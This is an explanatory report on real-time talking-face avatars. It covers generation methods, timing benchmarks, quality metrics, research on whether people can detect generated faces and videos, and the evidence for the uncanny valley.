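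where δ is the share of the frequency range that should be quiet, ε is the strength of the motion left in that range relative to the peak, and σ² is the amount of new variation in each frame. Suppose nine-tenths of the range should be quiet (δ = 0.9) and the generator suppresses it to one ten-thousandth of the peak. Then σ² is at most 0.00025, and the face hardly varies at all. If the generator allows more variation, the face jitters.

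The program generates the random numbers itself, independently of the conversation, so it can draw the next few seconds' worth in advance and smooth them without waiting. In a blind study of 684 comparisons, 19 people found FaceGAN's motion more natural than its rivals' 57% of the time and its lip movements about as accurate. The rivals included a diffusion model that takes 500 steps.

### Keeping the same face for an hour

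Identity drift, in which the face gradually looks less like the photograph, is a bigger problem in live use because a user may talk to a companion avatar all evening, while a salesperson's clip ends before the drift matters.

Live Avatar's remedy is to store the past blocks with some noise left in them. The noise hides fine detail, including any accumulated flaws, but leaves the broad movement visible. The network takes the movement from this noisy memory and the person's appearance from a permanent clean reference frame. Huang and colleagues tested this on 15 videos of more than five minutes each. Similarity to the reference image, where 1 is identical, was 0.97 with the noisy memory and 0.81 with a clean one. They also ran the model for 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours.

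Live Avatar uses the photograph as its reference frame only for the first block, then replaces it with the first frame it generated. It does this because a real photograph differs slightly from anything the model produces, and over time that difference washed out the colours. If the first generated frame gets something wrong about the person, the mistake is likely to stay for the whole session.

Avatar-Forever instead trains the model to recover from errors. Li, Ma and colleagues damage an early stretch of video, for example with blur or noise, and let the model generate four more stretches from it, so that the damage spreads as it would in real use. They then train the model to produce the correct next stretch. They show a continuous video of more than 11 minutes without visible drift, but one example is little evidence of how often the method fails. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (Li, Wang and colleagues,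 2026) concentrates on the start of the video, because every later frame inherits its errors. The model uses eight denoising steps on the first block, seven, six and five on the next three, and four on every block after that.

These methods suit a person who stays in one place. If the avatar stands up or walks to a window, a single reference frame no longer shows what the scene looks like. *InteractiveAvatar* (Song, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model two memories. One holds the most recent frames. The other holds a fixed number of older frames and adds a new one only if it makes the set more varied. Twenty near-identical frames of a seated woman would take up one place, leaving room for a frame of her standing up.

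### Listening and looking

Most conversational avatars take turns listening and speaking, but a full-duplex system can do both at once, as people do. The difference is most visible while the user is talking. A human listener nods, smiles, frowns or says "mm-hm", which signals the speaker to go on. A face generator that receives only the avatar's own voice can't react to the user, so at best the face blinks and sways during the user's turn.

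Several research systems take the user's voice as a second audio input. According to *EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026), most of them can't work live, because to generate a stretch of motion they need the user's audio for that whole stretch, including what the user has not yet said. Avatar Forcing avoids this by using only the audio that has already arrived.

EmbodiedHead uses a simpler arrangement, with one stream of sound and a label marking each frame as "speaking" or "listening". The program sets the label according to the source of the sound, which is either the language model's voice (speaking) or the microphone (listening). Without the label, the network had only the sound to work from, and the avatar sometimes opened its mouth while the user was talking. The label, applied in two places in the network, cut the error in mouth opening by about a fifth. The system draws 59 frames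 per second on an RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020. In paired comparisons, 22 participants preferred it to each of three rival systems at least 68% of the time. It receives no video of the user, so it can't return a silent smile.

An avatar can also respond to what the user means. If someone asks InteractiveAvatar for the time, its language model writes a spoken answer and describes an action, such as glancing at a watch, for the video generator to render. The language model also describes the pose the avatar should settle into afterwards, so that it can go back to listening.

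Gaze is harder, because its meaning depends on timing. Someone who looks away and falls silent mid-sentence is usually thinking and wants to keep speaking. A system that relies on sound detects only the silence and may start talking. An avatar's eyes have to follow the same conventions, since users may take a glance away to mean that it is thinking or has finished speaking. VASA-1 already has a control for gaze, so the difficulty is deciding where the avatar should look at each moment.

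### How close is the timing to a person's?

Nuance Labs says it paid attention to gaze as a turn-taking signal when it built Nuplex 1.0, the full-duplex model that runs its avatar Emma. The main number it published is about the timing of replies. It argues that an avatar should reply when a person would, not simply as fast as possible, because the fastest systems risk cutting people off.

To measure this, the company took 1,785 questions from its own recordings of real conversations. It compared when each system began to reply with when the person in the original conversation had answered. Nuplex's reply times overlapped with the human ones by 89%, and the next closest system's by 35%.

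Comparing systems' reply times with those of real people is a better test than ranking systems by speed, and Nuplex won by a wide margin. But Nuance Labs, which sells Nuplex, chose the questions, recorded the conversations and ran the test. If Nuplex was trained on similar recordings, it had an advantage over its rivals in that style of conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Live and Google's Gemini Live ran over the internet, so their times include network delay. The published chart also appears to compare the overall spread of reply times. If so, a system could score well even if it answered quickly where people hesitated and hesitated where people answered quickly.

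The test covers only the start of replies to questions. It doesn't measure the quality of the reply, how the system handled a pause in mid-sentence, or what the face did while the user was speaking. The rivals the company names are voice systems, so the result is no evidence that Emma's face is better timed than another avatar's.

*VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested much of what that comparison omits. The team, mostly at Nvidia, selected 237 clips from real two-person video calls, each centred on one of 11 behaviours, such as a nod, a laugh, an interruption or a pause with the eyes turned away. They played one person's side of the call to an AI system, recorded its response, and had a language model score the response from 0 to 5.

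They found no publicly available full-duplex system that both received and produced video, so they combined Google's Gemini 2.5 voice model with two commercial avatars, from Anam and Keyframe:

| | Real person | Gemini + Anam | Gemini + Keyframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of the conversation (0–5) | 4.42 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| Suitable nonverbal cues (0–5) | 3.18 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| Responses with the expected timing | 78% | 44% | 31% |
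| Median delay, milliseconds | 900 | 2,840 | 3,520 |

The human delay of 900 milliseconds is longer than the usual 200, probably because the clips contain pauses, laughter and interruptions instead of plain questions and answers. The two avatars did worst on nonverbal cues because, as noted above, their faces move only when their voices do. The chains that Mazumdar and colleagues tested cannot produce such cues during the user's turn. They conclude that no chain of this kind can, but the same voice model could be combined with a face generator such as Avatar Forcing, which also receives the user's voice and movements.

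Systems that could see the user had trouble as well. The researchers tested seven voice models with and without the user's video, and the video never improved the overall score. Most of the models received one frame per second, which is too slow to catch a signal that lasts a second or two. One small model, Mini-Omni2, responded to about nine clips in ten by describing what it saw instead of carrying on the conversation.

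VideoFDB has its own weaknesses. The clips are all in English. The judge works from transcripts and written descriptions by other models, so it can miss whatever they left out. Real people scored only 3.18 out of 5 for suitable nonverbal cues, which suggests either that the scoring is crude or that people are less expressive on video calls than a high score requires. The models tested are also ageing, since the benchmark dates from May and Google has since launched its live avatars with Gemini 3.8.

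Nuplex came out six months after VideoFDB. Running it on those 237 clips, which Nuance Labs did not choose, would show whether its good timing extends to nods, pauses and interruptions.

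## How realistic are the results, and can people tell them from real video?

A talking face needs more than well-timed replies to seem real. Rakesh and colleagues list four other qualities that researchers look for: a consistent likeness to the person, a good picture, lips that match the sound, and natural movement. Standard programs score likeness, picture quality and lip movement, and most papers on new systems include a table of these scores. The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they don't measure whether viewers would take the video for real, which researchers have to learn by asking people.

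### What the automatic scores measure

The usual score for picture quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a set of real images with a set of generated ones. A neural network trained to recognise objects turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content. The program then computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

μ_r and μ_g are the average lists for the real and generated sets. Σ_r and Σ_g are tables of how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same statistics score 0. If each image came down to a single number, the formula would shrink to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. Suppose that number were the mouth opening, with an average of 5 in both sets but a standard deviation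 of 2 in the real one and 1 in the generated one. The score would be 1, a penalty for lack of variety.

The Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same formula to short clips, using a network trained on video, so the score reflects movement as well. To calculate it for VASA-1, Xu and colleagues used 25-frame clips shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. A one-second clip is too short to show a face drifting over ten minutes or repeating the same nod every few seconds, and shrinking the picture can hide bad teeth. FVD also doesn't measure the soundtrack, and it is calculated for a whole collection of videos, so one grotesque video in fifty may barely change the score.

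To score identity, a face-recognition network turns the photograph and each generated frame into lists of numbers, a and b, and the program measures the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The metric averages the result over all the frames. A frozen copy of the photograph would score a perfect 1. Real people turn their heads and laugh, which is why genuine footage scored only 0.861 in HeyGen's test. A system that scores higher than genuine footage may be keeping the face too still.

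Lip-sync scores come from SyncNet, a pair of networks built by Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman. One network takes five frames of the mouth and the other takes the matching 0.2 seconds of sound. Training moves their outputs closer together when the mouth and sound belong to the same moment, and further apart when they don't. To grade a video, the usual program slides the soundtrack forwards and backwards by up to 15 frames and measures the average gap d(k) at each shift k:

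distance = min d(k)

confidence = median d(k) − min d(k)

If the gap is 7 at the best shift and 14 at a typical one, the distance is 7 and the confidence is 14 − 7 = 7. A mouth that opens and closes at random fits about equally well at every shift, so its confidence is close to 0.

### Why a generated face can beat real footage

Xu and colleagues scored both real and generated video, using 32 one-minute clips of 17 people, mostly from lectures and online coaching. They also measured how much the head moved between frames and trained a network to judge whether the head movement suited the speech. Higher scores are better for lip-sync and for the match between head movement and speech, while lower scores are better for Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how much generated video differs from real video.

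| | Lip-sync confidence | Head movement suits speech | Amount of head movement | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | 7.19 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 29 |
| VASA-1 without audio guidance | 7.13 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 117 |
| VASA-1, standard guidance (λ = 0.5) | 7.96 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 106 |
| VASA-1, strong guidance (λ = 2) | 8.30 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 104 |
| SadTalker | 5.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 215 |

VASA-1 scored higher than real video on lip-sync because it used guidance, which exaggerates the effect of sound on the face. Real speakers mumble, smile through their words and turn away from the microphone, which weakens the link between sound and face that SyncNet measures. Without guidance, VASA-1 scored about the same as real video. SyncNet's confidence was highest at λ = 2, the setting that produced gaping mouths and jittery heads. Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 10 also raised the confidence, to 8.29,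 but the head moved about a quarter less and the FVD got worse.

A system should aim for the same lip-sync score as real footage, and a higher score is no improvement. Some systems also have an advantage on this test. For example, a lip-sync network corrected Wav2Lip during training, and researchers grade it with a similar network. The two head-movement scores are harder to inflate, and VASA-1 did worse than real people on both at its standard setting.

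*Beyond Lip Sync* (2026) checked how well computed quality scores agree with viewers' judgments. Raters saw a real recording of a person saying a sentence, with eight systems' versions below it in shuffled order, and picked the best for qualities such as lip-sync. LatentSync 1.6 had the smallest pixel-by-pixel error around the mouth but got few votes. A blurred mouth can have a low error because it is never very wrong at any one pixel, but raters preferred a sharp one. Scores that compare texture agreed with the votes much better, though eight systems are too few to say how closely.

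Human ratings are also flawed, because people who rate one quality of a talking face are probably reacting to its other qualities too. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people how well an animated character's gestures matched its speech. The participants rated the same gestures higher when the character's lips moved and its eyes blinked than when its face was frozen.

### Can people tell still faces apart when asked?

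Research on this began with photographs. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid showed 315 people 128 faces each, some real and some made by Nvidia's StyleGAN2 generator. The participants classified 48% correctly, about the same as guessing. Another 219 people, who had a short lesson and feedback on every answer, reached 59%.

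In an experiment with 124 adults, Elizabeth Miller and colleagues (2023) found that participants judged 66% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 51% of the real White faces. They called this "AI hyperrealism" and found it again when they reanalysed earlier data. The participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. One likely cause of the effect is that StyleGAN2 learned mainly from White faces and produces rather average ones. BPS's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes a theory that people take an average face for a typical human. In a second experiment, 610 adults noticed features that did distinguish AI faces from real ones, but they took signs of an AI face as signs of a real one, and vice versa. A machine-learning program given the same features sorted the faces accurately.

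Hyperrealism has been found in White faces from one generator, and the results for other generators vary. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that the newer ones were not always harder to spot. Each generator has its own faults. In samples of 100 faces, 20% to 50% of those from StyleGAN3 had misshapen teeth or the wrong number of teeth, while none of GPT-5's did. More than half the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is newer than StyleGAN3, had skin that was too smooth. Teaching participants about such faults improved their accuracy for most of the generators, and 342 of them were still about as accurate five months later.

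Being good at recognising faces helps people only a little in spotting fakes. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes a test in which 36 "super-recognisers", people with top scores on face-recognition tests, did only slightly better than 89 motivated volunteers. Knowing the person doesn't help much either, which matters for impersonation because the victim often knows the face. Robin Kramer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make pictures of celebrities, and participants couldn't tell them from photographs. Neither knowing the celebrity well nor having other real photographs of the same person to compare helped much.

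Two reviews appear to disagree about whether people detect deepfakes better than chance. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 55.5% across all media, 53.2% for images and 57.3% for video. Because the 95% interval for video (47.8% to 66.6%) includes 50%, they describe performance as at chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, reviewed 36 studies of still faces only, with 13,197 participants. They found an accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people do better than chance.

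The two estimates are nearly the same. A result that isn't reliably different from 50% is compatible with a small real ability, and Stockner and colleagues found one, but it is too small to help much when checking a profile picture. Training, feedback or AI help raised accuracy to 65.1% in Diel and colleagues' review and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues'. Both averages combine studies with very different results. Diel and colleagues finished searching for studies in October 2024, so their average includes almost nothing made with current tools.

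### Textbook expressions

A generated face can pass for a photograph and still show emotion in an unusual way. According to Nuance Labs, Kramer and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated faces show prototypical expressions that are more intense and easier to label than those in photographs of people posing. OwnYourAI's *AI-generated face images of emotional expressions* summarises what appears to be the same study. Participants named the emotion correctly for 91% of ChatGPT's faces and rated their intensity at 6.40 on average, compared with 84% and 5.77 for the posed photographs. Both companies sell AI services, and Nuance Labs uses the finding to promote its own avatar.

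The comparison was with people posing for a camera, who already exaggerate their expressions, so the gap between a generated smile and one in ordinary conversation is probably wider.

An exaggerated expression doesn't seem to reveal that a still picture is AI-generated. In *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, participants judged whether pictures of emotional faces showed a real person or came from AI. Even the least convincing groups of pictures scored close to "Can't decide". Exaggeration may be easier to notice in a video, because viewers see the same full-strength smile every time the conversation turns cheerful, but these studies used single images.

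### Can people tell video apart when asked?

Moving faces give viewers more clues than still ones. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested students at the same university on both still and moving faces. The 2,203 who rated still faces did little better than guessing. Another 1,901 watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them fake, and got 63% right. The fakes came from a dataset made for a detection contest several years ago and mostly involved face swapping, so they are easier to spot than today's best fakes.

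*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024) gave viewers speeches by politicians, with fake voices from either an actor or speech synthesis. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants judged about four videos each. The smallest test, in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026), asked ten people about real videos that Wav2Lip had re-dubbed with new words.

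| Study | Kind of fake | Real videos judged correctly | Fakes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human detection of political speech deepfakes* | Politicians, actor's voice | 86% | 83% |
| *Human detection of political speech deepfakes* | Politicians, synthetic voice | 86% | 72% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 79% | 72% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Mostly face swaps | 75% | 50% |
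| *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency* | Re-dubbed lips | 92% | 35–37% |

In every row, people did worse on the fakes, because viewers who are unsure tend to answer "real". How confident they feel is also little guide to whether they are right. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, people made more mistakes on the fakes but were about equally confident, with average ratings of 3.57 for real videos and 3.56 for fakes.

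Wav2Lip is six years old and blurs the mouth, yet it fooled viewers most often. Re-dubbing changes only a small area of the picture, so viewers have few signs to notice. The same ten people caught 87% to 88% of cruder fakes, which put new sound over unaltered video, so they were paying attention to the lips. Ten people in their twenties are too few for a reliable percentage, but the drop in detection with Wav2Lip is large. Synthetic voices also fooled more viewers than actors' voices did, and talking faces made from photographs usually have synthetic voices.

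Few experiments test faces that recent systems animated from one photograph. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) came close in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*. They recruited 271 people online and showed each one 20 silent five-second clips from a pool that included output from VASA-1 and seven other generators. The participants did poorly on the best fakes, even though nearly three-quarters had used AI tools. Because the clips were silent, participants couldn't notice lip movements that didn't match the speech.

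Two tests from this autumn used newer fakes. For *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a collection of recent talking-head fakes, 30 people rated muted videos from it and three other collections on a scale of 1 to 4, and it scored highest, at 2.83. Flaws are easier to see in a close-up talking head than in a face swap, which changes only a small part of a genuine scene. The ratings only compare the collections, so they don't show what share of viewers would believe a fake was real. In *BabelFake* (2026), videos from two face-swapping programs, CanonSwap and InSwapper, passed as real in half of all judgements. Fakes that fool people don't always fool detection software.

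These experiments are also easier than real life in one respect, because viewers know to expect many fakes. Suppose someone as accurate as the participants in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study watches 1,000 videos online, ten of them fake. They will catch five of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 250 of the 990 real videos, so about one in fifty of the videos they suspect will be fake.

### Do people notice without being asked?

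In *Avatars versus the people*, Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2025) tested whether people notice computer-made faces when, as in everyday life, nobody tells them to look for fakes. They photographed 40 people, scanned their heads in 3D, and turned the scans into still pictures that resembled the photographs. Fifty participants rated how realistic the pictures were, without knowing that some were computer-made. They then answered two open questions, one of which was whether they had noticed anything unusual about the faces. Only 14 participants (28%) mentioned anything like an avatar or computer graphics.

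The same people did far better once they knew about the avatars. They sorted 87% of the sharper pictures correctly when shown them one at a time, though they still took nearly one avatar in five for a photograph. They got 94% right when shown an avatar and a photograph of the same person side by side. The 87% can't be compared directly with the 28%, which is a share of people rather than pictures, but the two figures suggest that accuracy in a test overstates what people notice when nobody has raised the subject.

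When the researchers revealed that there had been avatars and asked whether participants had noticed, 84% said yes. The second experiment makes it doubtful that most had noticed without mentioning it. In that experiment, 25 people saw only avatars and 25 saw only photographs. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any avatars, 19 of the first group said yes, and so did 12 of the second. Leading questions produce many false memories, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they have come across deepfakes.

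The avatar group in that experiment saw 40 pictures, ordered from most to least lifelike. After the first ten, 20% of the group had mentioned avatars without prompting. After all 40, 52% had, compared with 16% of the people who saw photographs. In a third experiment, participants rated how attractive, dominant and trustworthy the faces were, so the task contained no hint about realism. Eleven of the 30 who saw avatars mentioned them, compared with two of the 30 who saw photographs.

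This is the best evidence on whether people notice an artificial face without being prompted, but it comes from still pictures of 3D scans. A talking face made from one photograph moves and speaks, which gives viewers more chances to notice a mistake, though viewers who are following an argument or arranging a refund have less attention for details such as the teeth. Typed answers probably also miss some people who thought a face looked artificial and didn't find it worth reporting.

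### Can people tell in a live call?

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people on live video calls can tell a real person from a generated face. The closest research is on detection software. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes scams in which an attacker impersonates a trusted person on a call, and proposes a program that tries to detect the fake from the caller's gaze. The use of commercial avatars doesn't provide evidence either. Nuance Labs says that Emma never claims to be human, so Emma's users already know they aren't talking to a person.

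People might spot fakes more or less often on live calls than in studies that use recorded clips. On a call, they can interrupt, ask the other party to turn sideways, or smile and see whether a smile comes back. They might also notice the slow replies and unresponsive faces that Mazumdar and colleagues measured in two commercial avatars, even if every frame looked perfect. But most people on a call believe they already know who is on the other end, and small windows, compressed video and bad connections offer an innocent explanation for a frozen face or lips that lag behind the sound.

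Slow replies are a weakness of avatars that speak for a chatbot. An impostor can avoid the delay by using reenactment, in which a live performer controls the face. The face then nods, hesitates and answers like a person, so a caller who has learned to listen for a pause before the reply won't hear one.

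## What is the uncanny valley, and how strong is the evidence for it?

The uncanny valley is the hypothesis that people like artificial figures more as the figures become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when a figure looks almost human and seems eerie, then recovers when it looks fully human. Finding a face eerie is different from detecting that it is generated. A viewer can know that a face is generated and find it charming, or mistake it for a real person and still feel uneasy.

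Almost all the general evidence comes from robots, computer-drawn characters and edited photographs, and most of it from still pictures.

### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published the idea in 1970 in a little-known Japanese journal. According to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), the English name dates from a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt. The first complete authorised English translation was *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012).

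Mori drew his graph without measurements. The horizontal axis is human likeness, and the vertical axis is *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that translators have rendered as "familiarity" and more recently as "affinity". An industrial robot, which has an arm but no face, is near the bottom left because people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot with a head and limbs is halfway up the first hill. Near the bottom of the valley is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, which passes for a real one until someone shakes it and finds it cold and limp. Healthy people are at the top of the second peak.

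Mori also claimed that movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. People see a switched-off factory robot as a greasy machine, but they warm to it a little if its gripper moves like a hand. A prosthetic hand becomes creepier when it moves. He described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. When it smiled at half speed, it looked creepy instead of happy. This is his closest example to a talking face, because only the timing changed, not the robot's appearance.

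He advised designers to aim for the first peak, with a figure that is likeable and plainly artificial, rather than risk the valley on the way to the second. He had not thought deeply about why the eerie feeling exists, but suspected an instinct for self-preservation, since a dead body also looks human and is cold, pale and still.

### Why would a nearly human face be eerie?

Researchers have since proposed many causes. Five come up often, and they predict different things:

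| Explanation | Source of the unease | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Some features look real and others artificial | Artificial eyes in a realistic face are eerier than a face that is artificial throughout |
| Category doubt | The viewer can't decide whether the thing is human | The eeriest face is the one people find hardest to classify |
| Violated expectations | A human appearance leads the brain to expect human behaviour | A lifelike android that moves like a machine is worse than a plain robot that does |
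| Disease avoidance | The face resembles a corpse or a sick person | People who are more disturbed by death find such faces eerier |
| Misplaced mind | The viewer senses feelings in a machine, or none in a person | A machine said to have feelings is unsettling whatever it looks like |

Category doubt, which the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch proposed in 1906, is the oldest of these explanations. The mismatch and violated-expectations explanations overlap. *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect* (MacDorman and Chattopadhyay, 2015) suggests that mismatched features disturb people because they lead the brain to make conflicting predictions.

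The evidence for the disease-avoidance explanation is mostly indirect. In a study by MacDorman and Entezari, people who disliked touching dead bodies or walking through graveyards also found androids eerier. That correlation fits the explanation, but it would also appear if some people were more easily unsettled in general.

Unlike the other explanations, the misplaced-mind explanation doesn't depend on appearance. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2012 that people were unnerved by a machine that could feel and by a human who couldn't. Their materials included a written description of a supercomputer, which has no face.

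Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, tested nine classes of theory by having 136 people rate ten kinds of picture for eeriness and coldness. The theory of configural processing, which holds that people read a face as a whole pattern and are very sensitive to the spacing of its parts, predicted eight of the nine significant effects. So did an extended version of the theory that unusual features are more unsettling on more human-looking figures. Threat avoidance, which includes the avoidance of disease, predicted seven. These scores are too close to show which theory is best.

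### Mismatch against doubt

MacDorman and Chattopadhyay designed an experiment in which the mismatch and category doubt explanations predicted different results. They photographed six people, two animals and four objects, such as a camera and a washing machine, and made a matching 3D computer model of each. They laid each photograph over its model and varied the photograph's transparency to make a series of pictures from fully artificial to fully real. In the control series, every part of the face became real at the same rate. In the other series, the eyes, eyelashes and mouth became real before or after the skin, nose and eyebrows.

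The 548 participants, all students, each saw some of the 12 subjects. They sorted the pictures as fast as they could into "real" and "computer animated", then rated them for eeriness and warmth. In every series, people found the pure computer model the eeriest, and they also sorted it fastest and with the most agreement. If doubt causes the uncanny feeling, the eeriest picture should have been the one that divided people most evenly.

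The evidence for mismatch was stronger, though the effect was small. Human faces with artificial eyes and mouths in more realistic skin were 0.26 standard deviations eerier than evenly blended faces (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much ratings vary). Faces with realistic eyes and mouths in artificial skin were 0.13 standard deviations eerier. Mismatch also made the animals slightly eerier but had almost no effect on the objects. The eyes and mouth mattered more than the rest of the face, although they cover much less of it.

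These differences were small compared with the general effect of realism. In the control series, eeriness fell steadily as the face became more real, with no valley. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay don't count this against Mori, because he placed the valley on the less human side of dolls and puppets, which nobody mistakes for people. They also assume that a computer-modelled face contains hidden mismatches, because modellers find eyes harder to get right than skin. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. If even a fully artificial face counts as mismatched, it is hard to see what result would refute the theory.

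Other psychologists argued that the findings still fit a category-based account, in which people avoid things they can't categorize as they would avoid strangers. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2017) rejected this in a reply, *Categorization-based stranger avoidance does not explain the uncanny valley effect*. A related experiment with 365 participants, *Familiar faces rendered strange* (2016), found that inconsistent realism made people and animals, but not objects, look unfamiliar as well as eerie.

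### What counts as a valley

A researcher can't find a valley by comparing two robots, or by checking whether liking and human-likeness rise together. The test needs at least three levels of likeness, with the middle one liked less than both of the others. With many figures, the usual approach is to fit a curve to the ratings. The simplest one that can rise, fall and rise again is a cubic:

liking = a + b·x + c·x² + d·x³

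Here x is human-likeness, and a, b, c and d are the values that best fit the ratings. If d is positive, the curve has a peak followed by a dip when c² is greater than 3bd, and rises all the way when it is not.

If liking followed the curve x³ − 3x, with x running from −2 (mechanical) to 2 (human), it would rise from −2 to 2 at x = −1, fall back to −2 at x = 1, and return to 2 at the human end. A study that showed people only figures between x = 1 and x = 2 would find a steady rise and no valley. Studies therefore need figures across the whole range, spaced closely enough that one ugly robot can't create the dip.

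### Robot faces

*Navigating a social world with robot partners* (Mathur and Reichling, 2016) met both conditions better than most earlier studies. The researchers gathered 80 faces of real robots through an internet search with fixed rules, instead of choosing ones they found creepy. Participants' ratings of how much they liked the faces formed a clear valley, as did ratings of a second, digitally composed set. The valley may also have slightly affected how much people trusted the robots with money in an investment game, but that evidence is weak.

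A larger study followed, with its methods registered in advance. In *Uncanny but not confusing* (2020), Mathur, Reichling and colleagues assembled 122 robot faces and 60 human ones, all shown from the front with neutral expressions, and checked that no part of the range from robot to human was sparsely filled. The 358 participants, at six universities and colleges in four countries, rated each face for human-likeness, sorted it as "robot" or "human", and rated how friendly or creepy it would be to deal with. They did these tasks about a week apart so that their answers in one would be less likely to influence the next.

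Again there was a clear valley, but it differed from Mori's drawing. People still moderately disliked the faces at the first peak, whereas Mori described people feeling affection for toy robots. The lowest point was closer to the mechanical end of the scale than to the human end.

The sorting task also tested category doubt. The program recorded the path of each participant's mouse, because a person torn between two answers tends to wander or change direction on the way to a button. People did not switch from "robot" to "human" at the bottom of the valley, and a statistical analysis found no sign that confusion caused the dislike. This agrees with MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's result, although the two teams used different pictures and methods.

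The 2020 study is the best single piece of evidence that the valley exists, but its participants were 21 years old on average and the faces didn't move. Its rating scale also combined "unpleasant" and "creepy" at one end, so it can't show whether people found the faces at the bottom of the valley eerie or merely disagreeable.

### The sceptics' case

The earlier *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found much less support for a simple uncanny valley in the 17 studies that met its standards. Only one of the eight studies that could have found such a valley did, using pictures of prosthetic hands. In seven of nine studies, liking generally rose with human-likeness. The mismatch explanation had better support, as all four studies that mixed artificial and human features found that the mixture made people more uneasy.

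Mori's claim about movement had no reliable support. In two studies, people liked movement more the more human-like it was, with no valley. But the studies of mismatch had used only still or written material, so Kätsyri and colleagues left open whether movement strengthens the effect of mismatch. Du and colleagues compared seven styles of animated body in experiments and advise against giving the most lifelike avatars unreliable movements, because the combination can increase negative feelings.

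Counting results this way ignores the size of each effect and the number of participants. Still, one positive result in eight is weak support, and sceptics have several reasons to doubt even the positive findings.

**Choice of figures.** Some studies include zombies or visibly ill characters among the nearly human figures, which people dislike for reasons other than how human they look. Pictures from films and games also differ in expression, lighting and pose. Mathur's two studies handle these problems fairly well, but few other researchers have taken as much care.

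Many researchers create in-between faces by morphing, or blending two pictures on a computer. The middle pictures are processed the most, so blurs and double edges appear where a valley should be. In one study, MacDorman and Chattopadhyay noticed a face with two noses, and two participants said they had judged the pictures by the visual noise. Studies that blended closely matched faces and hid the hair and ears found no dip. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, reply that a human face and its matching avatar are too alike for the blends between them to reach the valley. Blends of a person with a robot, an animal or a cartoon do show a dip, but pairs that differ this much are also the most likely to produce blending faults, so morphs can't settle the question. Photographs of real robots avoid these faults.

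Participants in different studies have rated how eerie, likeable, familiar, pleasant or strange a figure was, and researchers have treated these ratings as interchangeable. But a dull face can be unlikeable without being eerie. In 2010 Chin-Chang Ho and Karl MacDorman published a questionnaire that separates eeriness from warmth and attractiveness, and later studies have used it. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman acknowledge, however, that nobody has yet shown that any measure can distinguish uncanniness from similar feelings such as fear and disgust.

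Many experiments found that liking simply increased with realism. Mathur and colleagues reply that these experiments often used a few very human-like pictures, all on the far side of the valley, as in the cubic example above. They found their own valley near the mechanical end, which supports this explanation. But researchers could use it to excuse any failed test unless they say in advance where the valley should be. The explanation also implies that a still portrait from a modern face generator is probably past the valley already.

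### What 72 studies show together

Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman combined the results of 72 studies and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. When the team dropped the 66 least precise results, the average fell to 0.68. The true average may be lower still, because the team had to leave out another 26 studies that met the criteria but lacked necessary details, mostly about effects that were not significant. However, the distribution of significance levels gave no sign that publication bias or selective analysis had produced the whole effect.

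The average combines two comparisons, and only the second is good evidence for a valley. The first measures how much better people respond to real humans than to nearly human figures. That effect was 1.34, but it would also appear if liking rose steadily with human likeness. The second measures how much better people respond to cruder figures than to nearly human ones, which a steady rise can't explain. That effect was 0.64, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.86, based on 85 results.

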